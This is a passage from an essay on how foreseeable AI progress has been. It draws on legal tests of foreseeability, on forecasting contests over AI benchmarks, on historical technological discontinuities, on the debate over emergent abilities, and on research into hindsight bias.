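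The 1966 decision also set a low threshold. The risk of fire was small but real, and the engineer could have removed it at no cost by stopping the leak. A court may therefore call a risk foreseeable even when its probability is far below the substantial probability that "foreseeable" requires here.

Courts treat the parts of a forecast separately as well. To be liable, a defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but usually need not have been able to foresee its extent. In Smith v Leech Brain, decided in 1962, a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip, the burn set off a cancer, and he died. His employer was liable for his death, although it could have foreseen only a burn. We can't carry this rule over to AI, because gains of six points and 43 points on MATH are the same kind of event, and the argument is entirely about their size.

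Patent law uses a different imaginary observer. In the United States, an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious, before the filing date, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. The law assumes that this person knows all the relevant published work, which no real engineer does, but has only ordinary creativity. In KSR v. Teleflex (2007), the Supreme Court held that attaching an electronic sensor to an adjustable accelerator pedal was obvious, because there was a recognised need, the parts were familiar, and a skilled person could have expected the combination to work. People who call o1 obvious make a similar argument. It is weakest on whether anyone could have expected success, because simple ideas in machine learning often fail at first.

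An advance in AI can be foreseeable to the skilled person of patent law, who has read everything, but not to the reasonable person of negligence law, who knows only what someone in their job should know. A government adviser is closer to the reasonable person. An advance can also be foreseeable without being obvious in the patent sense, because it is possible to predict that something will arrive without knowing how to make it. In the first edition of their AI textbook, in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the chart of chess programs' ratings and predicted that the machines would match the world champion in 1997. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out, they were right.

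When several people independently invent the same thing at about the same time, American courts also treat that as evidence that the invention was obvious. In a 2010 case about a machine for breaking apart stacks of corrugated board, the appeals court for patents weighed the fact that other companies had built similar machines around the same time against the patent. But judges don't treat this as decisive. For most of the patent system's history, American law had a procedure for choosing between two people who had invented the same thing, which would have made no sense if every such invention were obvious.

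The sociologist Robert Merton made a stronger claim about science. In 1961 he reported that he and Elinor Barber had studied 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. He concluded, as he said several others had before him, that multiple discoveries are the normal pattern and that apparently single ones need explaining. Often a discovery appears single because rivals gave up once someone else had published.

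If Merton was right, the state of a field largely determines what its members find next, and well-informed observers should often be able to predict it. But the historian Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that luck could produce similar figures. If 1,000 men each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, on average two men will grab the same apple in 184 cases and three in 61, which is close to Merton's counts. About 368 apples will be left untouched. So a field can be ready for a discovery that nobody makes for years, and simultaneous discovery is stronger evidence that something was within reach than that anyone could have predicted when it would be found.

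### What forecasters said about AI

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group paid for a forecasting contest about four AI benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool per question by predicting the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

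The best system had solved 6.9% of MATH when the contest began, and the forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%. Minerva, a Google language model, reached 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the tails of their forecasts. The forecasters did better on two other benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than they predicted on video understanding, and somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate tampering.

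The forecasters had named about 52% as the likely MATH score for 2025, so they were nearly right about the size but expected it three years too late. Steinhardt had thought at the time that even the 2025 forecast was too optimistic. When his group published MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. Google published its result on the day the forecasts came due, the last day it could have counted for 2022.

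Weak forecasters and the platform's restrictions don't seem to fully explain the miss. Hypermind limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, but Lifland, who took part, wrote afterwards that the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, for a separate forecast without the limit. They gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026, four years later.

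One reader of Steinhardt's post thought the jump on MATH was partly foreseeable. When the forecasters made their predictions, researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH, with simple methods, so a forecaster should have allowed for large gains from more effort alone. Scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. The reader thought, admittedly with hindsight, that even an 80% score on MATH had deserved a probability above 5%. That view seems about right. A careful forecaster in 2021 could have given a score of 50% perhaps a one in ten chance, but had no good reason to give it more.

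The case for a higher figure was stronger by the spring of 2022, after Google researchers had published striking results from prompting models to work step by step.

Some forecasters learned from the miss. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, and both results fell well inside his range. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again, although they had four more weeks of information. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their central estimate of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing systems would give about 74.2%. This is the clearest case in the record of paid forecasters missing an advance that was foreseeable from published evidence.

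The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what actually happened in AI. The surprisals in the table follow from those probabilities. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

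| Outcome | Superforecasters | Surprisal | Experts | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |

These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. On AI, the superforecasters were also slow to pick up news. In the first round, their 95th-percentile forecast for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, at about the time Google announced 50.3%. The experts did better, perhaps only because more of them had heard about Google's result.

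Christiano and Yudkowsky also bet on the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. They wanted a question on which their views of takeoff led to different predictions. This was hard to find because, according to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky also expected steady growth until the sudden end. They eventually settled on whether an AI could win gold by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

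In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results, each with five of the six problems solved. The surprisal was 3.6 bits for Christiano and at most 2.6 for Yudkowsky. Given that one-bit difference, someone who had found them equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, on this evidence alone. The shift is modest, and neither of them had thought gold likely. Two companies reached the same score within days of each other, so the result was probably well within reach by 2025, but this is little evidence of what anyone could have known in 2021.

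More recent forecasts have been mixed in accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey around the end of 2024, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and its social media posts. The group was not especially sceptical, as half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning engineering. But they predicted 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and the best system reached 82%. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

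In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began to survey a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The median forecast is therefore a fair guide to what the group expected, but it can miss what the best-informed member foresaw.

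In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, by solving five of the 15 problems. A reader pointed out that the four leading models had each solved one problem beforehand, and three different problems between them. The panel's forecast was clearly too low, but on a test this small a couple of problems make the difference between a good forecast and a bad one.

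In spring 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizons. One version of this measure is the length of software task, based on how long a human expert would need, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

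### Misses on the trend and off it

Some forecasts missed because a trend broke. Epoch AI recalculated the revenue forecasts as if everyone had started from the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, and even tripling gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of 4.8, so people who had continued the trend as they understood it were wrong because growth sped up.

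But forecasters also missed results they could have predicted by extrapolating the trend. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen people gave for their Cybench forecasts and concluded that they went wrong partly because they discussed how hard the benchmark was instead of extending the existing trend. The forecasters also expected companies not to publish high hacking scores.

The time-horizon forecasts are a similar case. The panel's forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, which would put it at about six hours by the end of the year. The panel had in effect predicted a slowdown. Some of its members may have had good reasons to, but the forecast looked too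 low within three weeks, and that didn't require a break in the trend.

GPT-3 caused the same kind of surprise in 2020. Matthew Barnett, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten, showed that OpenAI's models had mostly continued the earlier trend on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this continuation was what had shocked people, because so many had been sure that making models bigger would stop working.

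In 2021, the MATH benchmark had only two or three scores, all from weak models, which was too few to establish a trend that later results could follow or break. Forecasters had to rely on judgment, and they predicted too little progress.

The recorded errors in forecasting AI capabilities are mostly underestimates, and they occur whether or not the trend breaks. An expert's surprise is therefore poor evidence of a discontinuity. A discontinuity is a little better as evidence of surprise, but that inference fails whenever someone has relevant information beyond the past trend.

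Someone who forecasts only by continuing the trend line looks at past scores and ignores papers, rumours and other signs of a coming jump. But they also never decide that a benchmark is too hard or that progress is about to slow. Across all 38 questions that had come due in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, on every subject, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no clear evidence that even the median beat the trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which suits extrapolation, so the comparison probably overstates how well it works for AI.

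To calculate this forecaster's surprisal, we need the spread around the trend line as well as the line itself. Suppose past records have scattered around the line in a bell curve, and a new system lands two standard deviations above it. The chance of a result at least that high was about 2.3%, so the surprisal is 5.5 bits. An engineer at the company who had seen early results and gave the advance an 80% chance has a surprisal of 0.3 bits. A sceptic who thought the line was about to flatten and gave the advance one chance in a thousand has a surprisal of 10 bits. A discontinuity is a large surprise for someone who only continues the line, but it can surprise other people much less or much more.

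## Four combinations, with a case of each

An advance can follow its trend or land well above it, and informed people may or may not predict it. The history of technology has a reasonable example of each of the four combinations.

| | Some people foresaw it on good grounds | Almost nobody in the field foresaw it |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the trend | Nuclear weapons (1945), the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), intercontinental missiles (1957) | The superconductor YBCO (1987) |
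| Close to the trend | Chess programs | AlexNet (2012), some abilities of large language models |

Most of these cases would move to another cell if we asked about a different date or chose a different measure.

### Nuclear weapons

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of it. According to Grace, chemical explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 on this measure in roughly a thousand years. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, scored about 4,500. If the earlier progress was exponential, the sum goes like this:

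1. Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, so the old rate was one doubling every 500 years.
2. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11.1 doublings.
3. At 500 years each, 11.1 doublings take about 5,600 years.

Other estimates differ because they start from slightly different data, but all of them put the bomb thousands of years ahead of the trend. Grace (2015) counted fewer than two doublings in 1,100 years and put the jump at about 6,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts it at about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 if the curve leaves out early gunpowder. A straight line gives about three million years.

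Changing the measure makes more difference. AI Impacts estimates that each extra early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the first nine bombs. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same force. A forum post, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, compares the cost per death. It finds the wartime bombs about as cheap as firebombing, even with development costs included, and nuclear bombs about ten times cheaper by 1950. The price data are thin, and the 1920 prices cover only the explosive material, so we can say only that explosive force didn't clearly get cheaper in 1945.

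Writers on AI often use the atomic bomb as an analogy for sudden progress. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the analogy is usually about the way a pile of uranium goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as somebody adds a little more. The jump in explosives, however, came mainly from the huge gap between the energy in chemical bonds and in atomic nuclei. The pile's threshold was also predictable. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they counted neutrons as the pile grew and worked out in advance roughly how many layers it would need.

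Whether anyone foresaw the bomb depends on the year. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The remark annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, and he soon thought of the chain reaction, in which a neutron breaks up an atom and frees two more neutrons, each of which can break up another atom. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know of an element that would behave like this, and his guesses were wrong.

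On the evidence available in 1933, Rutherford had the stronger case. Physicists were putting far more energy into their experiments than they got out. Szilard foresaw the mechanism, but a competent observer could not yet have assigned a substantial probability to a bomb by 1945.

The evidence then changed within a few months. At the end of 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that neutrons split uranium, and by the spring several laboratories had shown that each split frees more neutrons. Most physicists thought nuclear weapons plausible from about 1939, according to AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*

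In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government. They calculated that a bomb would need little more than a pound of uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily, and that five kilograms would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. The amount needed is actually tens of kilograms, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb.

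Anyone who read the memorandum could have forecast both the bomb and the break in the trend. A complete weapon that weighed five tons and exploded with the force of 4,000 tons of TNT would have a relative effectiveness of 800, which is more than 4,000 years of progress at the old rate.

Very few people read it. Harry Truman learned the details of the American project only after he became president in April 1945, and the public heard about it when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. One outsider, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Even the people who built the bomb could not predict its force. Before the first test in July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos bet on it, and their guesses ran from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. Isidor Rabi won with a guess of 18,000 tons.

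### Flight and missiles

Alcock and Brown's transatlantic flight broke the trend in crossing speed because aircraft had become faster than ships years before they could fly far enough. Many people expected it. The *Daily Mail* offered a prize for the crossing in 1913, and by the time war began in 1914, the American department-store heir Rodman Wanamaker had paid for a flying boat to attempt it. A forecaster could have estimated the date from the trend in aircraft range and the size of the jump from the trend in aircraft speed.

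Suppose a new technology matches the old one in speed, but some other limit keeps it out of use for another T years. If the new one improves by n percent a year and the old one by m percent, the new one will enter use about T × (n/m − 1) years ahead of the old trend. With a ten-year wait and annual improvements of 14% for the new technology and 1% for the old, the jump is about 130 years.

Intercontinental missiles had to make an even larger jump. A ballistic missile gets its speed at the start and then coasts, so it has to start fast to go far. Ignoring the air and the curvature of the Earth, its greatest range is v²/g, where v is the launch speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. To cover the 1,600 miles of the Atlantic, it has to start at about five kilometres a second, or about 7,000 knots over the ground. The fastest aircraft listed in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range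 military payload delivery*, the Lockheed Constellation of 1945, flew at 288 knots.

The Soviet R-7, which made the first successful flight of this kind in August 1957, travelled at perhaps 10,000 knots. AI Impacts puts its speed about 500 years ahead of the trend. The researchers aren't sure of the exact speed, but if the missile had been slow enough to be less than 100 years ahead, it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

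Grace argues that someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump. Rockets would be no use for crossing an ocean until they were fast enough, and by then they would be far faster than any aircraft. Physics set the minimum size of the jump, but the date was harder to predict because it depended on how much governments would spend on rockets. In December 1945, Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, told a Senate committee that nobody would build a 3,000-mile nuclear missile for a very long time. German V-2 rockets had begun to hit London from about 200 miles away a little over a year earlier, and Soviet engineers built a 3,000-mile missile in less than twelve years.

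### A superconductor that theory seemed to forbid

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. In 1911 physicists discovered the first one, mercury, which superconducts below 4.2 K, or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. By 1973 the record had risen slowly to 23 K, where it stayed. Physicists also had a successful theory, called BCS after its three inventors' initials, that seemed to set a limit of about 30 K.

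In early 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at 35 K in an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. A year later other researchers replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 K with the new material, YBCO. This broke the trend. The record had been rising by 0.41 K a year until 1986, so the gain of 58 K equalled about 141 years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) classifies it as a 140-year discontinuity. After that the record rose by 5.7 K a year.

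The main jump, to 93 K in 1987, came a year after the main surprise, the 1986 oxide. Grace thinks the oxide was surprising mostly for theoretical reasons. It was 26 years ahead of the trend, but the trend was rather uneven and she doesn't count it as robust. After Bednorz and Müller discovered the oxide, hundreds of laboratories started work on similar materials (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 1987). Paul Chu's group in Houston found that squeezing it raised its critical temperature to about 50 K, and hoped that replacing some of its atoms with smaller yttrium atoms would have a similar effect. A physicist who followed this work would have found 93 K far less surprising in February 1987 than in 1985.

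Even the 1986 discovery was not completely unexpected. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, Bednorz and Müller (1987) recall that Müller already knew of calculations that pointed to superconductivity at around 100 K in metallic hydrogen, which might exist at two to three million times atmospheric pressure. So the 30 K limit was a belief about ordinary materials. They also had a specific reason to try oxides. Certain metal ions, including copper, distort the crystal around them, and Bednorz and Müller hoped this would bind electrons together more strongly.

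But their reasons didn't lead them directly to the right compound. They began with nickel compounds in 1983, and by 1985 they were wondering whether what they were looking for existed. Then Bednorz read an article by French chemists who had studied an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper as a possible catalyst and measured its conductivity between 300°C and −100°C. Even −100°C is almost 140 degrees too warm for superconductivity to appear. When Bednorz tried to make the compound, he accidentally made mostly a different one, which was lucky, because the one he wanted turned out not to be a superconductor.

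Two people therefore had reason to think that something might be there, but it is hard to see how anyone in 1985 could have given it a high probability, and nobody had a good argument for 93 K.

### Chess

Chess programs are the easiest case because people measured their progress for decades. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump in the best rating between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years. AI Impacts' methodology page apparently dates the same jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years. The jump seems to have happened partly because the association began testing a much stronger program, Rybka 3, and using faster computers at the same time.

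People who used this record forecast well. Russell and Norvig's extrapolation to 1997 is one example, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reproduces another chart, apparently drawn around 1993, whose projection was approximately right. Machines had entered the range of human play by 1957 and took about half a century to reach the top of it, so by the 1990s forecasters had a long series of measurements within that range.

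People who forecast before there was much of a record did worse. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet that no program would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Kasparov was so astonished that he suggested human players had helped the machine.

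The chess record also has a jump if we measure the best machine at any price. Deep Blue ran on purpose-built chips. On standard hardware, the best program's rating did not pass the best human's until 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's match. The gap is only a rough guide to the size of the jump, because a player can win a short match against someone with a higher rating, but some of the gap must be due to IBM's spending.

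Programs then kept improving at the same pace, with no visible change in the curve where it passed the best human. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, from May 2014, is still the human record, while computers are now "in a completely different league", according to ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*.

### AlexNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010, researchers competed every year to write the program that labelled them most accurately. The best entry got 28.2% wrong in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, got 16.4% wrong. The 15.3% figure in some accounts comes from a version that also trained on extra images.

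AlexNet's size in years depends on which version of the error rate we extrapolate:

- The raw error had been falling by 2.4 points a year. AlexNet's gain of 9.4 points was worth 3.9 years, and one year had passed, so it was about three years early.
- On the logarithm of the error, it was about four years early.
- On one divided by the error, it was about six years early.

In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts considers the second and third methods more plausible, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. None of the methods shows a large discontinuity. But the trend is a single step between two contests. If the 2011 winner had got 24% wrong, the first method would put AlexNet less than a year ahead of the trend.

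It still surprised computer-vision researchers. The runner-up in 2012 got about 26% wrong, and most of the field had thought that hand-designed methods would keep beating neural networks, though networks of the same family had been reading handwritten digits since the 1990s and one had beaten people at recognising traffic signs in 2011. The surprise was mostly about which method won, which nobody could have predicted from a chart of error rates.

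The real break from the trend came after AlexNet. By 2015 the best entry's error rate was about 3.6%. If the error had kept shrinking by the same proportion each year as it did between 2010 and 2011, it would have reached that level in about 2033. So AlexNet marks a change of slope more than a jump, though nobody could have told which it was from the contest results in the autumn of 2012.

### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

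The same problem arose with large language models, in a form that researchers could study more closely. Developers train these models to predict the next piece of text. The loss, which measures how badly a model does this, is essentially the average surprisal of the text that actually comes next. It falls very regularly as developers increase model size, data and computation, and is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over several orders of magnitude.

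Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, contrasted this with specific abilities. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, when guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than a seasonal average. They thought companies could justify spending on bigger models because the general improvement was predictable, but couldn't say in advance which abilities, including harmful ones, those models would have.

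Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models don't have and larger models do. They collected dozens of examples in which models performed no better than chance up to some size and far better beyond it. One is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM then beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

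Some techniques hurt small models but helped large ones. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, made it worse at new tasks if it had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and better at around 100 billion. But other researchers soon got the same benefit in much smaller models of a different type, so the threshold was specific to a particular recipe, not to the ability itself.

Wei and colleagues inferred from their definition that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. That is true if you extrapolate scores on the same task, but other evidence, such as another measure of the same models, might have made the ability predictable. The jumps also appear partly because the tested models were far apart in size. GPT-3's largest version is 13 times the size of the next largest, so arithmetic could have improved gradually between them.

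### What the scoring rule does

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, at Stanford, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer, and the model earns a point only if every digit is right. Suppose also that mistakes in different digits are independent, so that the chance of a perfect answer is the chance of getting one digit right, multiplied by itself ten times. Now take six models, each trained with ten times as much computation as the one before:

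| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% |
| F | 99% | 90.4% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A forecaster who saw only the whole-answer results for A, B and C and extrapolated in a straight line would expect about 5% from D. A forecaster who saw the digit results would expect D to get 80% of digits right and could calculate the 10.7% from that.

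We can apply the same calculation to GPT-3's addition if we pretend that each answer has three independent digits. A score of 8% corresponds to 43% of digits right, and a score of 80% to 93%, so the scoring rule has turned roughly a doubling into a tenfold rise. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the improvement was smooth. They also deliberately produced apparently emergent abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing strict enough scoring rules.

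Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this. On the six tasks they checked, the loss improved even in small models whose scores were no better than chance, but they said this did not let them predict the size at which the score would rise sharply. They also pointed out that emergent abilities show up in classification tasks, where there are no long answers to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that picking one option also involves a threshold, because a model can come to give the right option much more probability before it starts to choose it.

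Another objection is that people often need all-or-nothing scores. An accountant has no use for a sum with nine correct digits out of ten. The sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score therefore reflects a real change in what the model can be used for. Schaeffer and colleagues' result matters more for predicting that rise than for describing its shape. If a score that gives partial credit rises steadily, a developer can track it and see the jump coming, provided that somebody has thought of the task and knows how high the score must be for the model to be useful.

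Some thresholds appear whichever score is used. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. The paper calls this a "very strong counterargument" to the idea that emergent abilities are a mirage, and it does refute the claim that every one is an artefact of scoring. But the task is artificial, so we can infer little from it about how many of the jumps on ordinary benchmarks have the same cause. The result also shows that a real threshold can be predictable, because anyone who knew the minimum number of layers could say which networks would fail.

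*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey with almost the same title as Wei and colleagues' paper, takes a position between the two camps. Continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. In some cases, models that differ only in their random starting point fall into two groups, one that has the ability and one that doesn't. Each model then jumps, while the average over many models climbs gradually. In other cases, the network's internal structure seems to reorganise during training. The survey's mixed conclusion seems right, although it found its papers by searching for the phrase "emergent abilities", which probably favours researchers who find the idea useful.

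### Predicting the average

Two studies from 2024 tested how much a forecaster could have known. David Owen, of Epoch AI, extrapolated language models' results on a set of hard tasks across a tenfold increase in training computation. His forecasts of the average score were off by about 6 percentage points on average. His forecasts for individual tasks were off by about 18, though they still beat chance. This pattern fits Ganguli and colleagues' comparison with the weather.

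Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analyzed the public results of about a hundred models and found that a few underlying factors account for most of the differences between them across many benchmarks. When they plotted supposedly emergent abilities against these factors instead of model size, several followed a smooth S-shaped curve that they could fit using weaker models alone.

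Both studies predicted models that already existed, so they are better evidence of what could have been predicted than of what anyone did predict. They also assume that the next model resembles the ones used to fit the curve. The common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from 2025, is a newer version of the same approach and has the same limitation. An average over many tasks therefore seems to be the most predictable thing about language models, but it is also the least informative about any particular danger.

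### Smooth on the right measure, sudden in its effects

The effective IQ of Astral Codex Ten's imaginary AI triples every year, and whether it breaks the trend depends on the scale used to draw the trend. In one year it goes from 66 to 200. On a logarithmic scale, this is one more point on a straight line, so the discontinuity is zero. On an ordinary scale, a straight line from the starting value of 0.1, about six years earlier, to 66 rises by about 11 points a year. The gain of 134 points equals about 12 years of progress at that rate, so the AI is 11 years early.

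More data would settle that disagreement in favour of the exponential, but nobody could work out from the curve alone what an AI at 200 can do that an AI at 66 cannot.

Astral Codex Ten reports a real case that Yudkowsky uses in his argument with Christiano. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. A biologist counting neurons would see two roughly equal steps. After the first, chimpanzees still lived much as other primates did, but the second produced language, mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies work directly on making their systems useful, so they should be less likely to miss such a large gain. That is a reason to expect fewer such surprises from AI, but the biologist could still have predicted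 the second quadrupling perfectly without knowing what it would do.

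## Hindsight bias on both questions

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how likely or predictable an outcome was once we know it happened. For example, knowing what the second quadrupling of neurons led to can make us think a clever enough biologist would have predicted it. The bias can distort the answer to either question about a jump. It makes the advance look more foreseeable than it was, and it makes any curve that passes through the new result look like the natural one to have drawn.

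### Fischhoff's experiments

The classic experiments are in Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group, which didn't know how the war ended, gave a probability to each of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence giving the ending, but each group got a different ending, so three of the four were told a false one.

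| Ending | Average probability from students told nothing | From students told this ending was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

People gave each ending a higher probability when they thought it had happened. This was true in all 24 comparisons across six versions of the experiment, and the average increase was 10.8 percentage points. The odds roughly doubled, and the effect was larger for endings that had seemed unlikely. Doubling the odds of an unlikely event lowers its surprisal by about one bit. The peace settlement had a surprisal of 3.0 bits for students who were told nothing and 1.9 bits for those who thought it had happened.

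The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. Knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. In a third, he asked students to guess the answers of others who hadn't been told the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. So people can't easily set aside what they know, even when asked to.

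People's memories of their own predictions make hindsight bias worse. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the students tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to the rest. Many events they had rated extremely unlikely did take place, but they remembered having rated almost none of these so low.

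Psychologists have since published more than 800 papers on the bias, according to *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012). The best-known meta-analysis (Guilbault and colleagues, 2004) found an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

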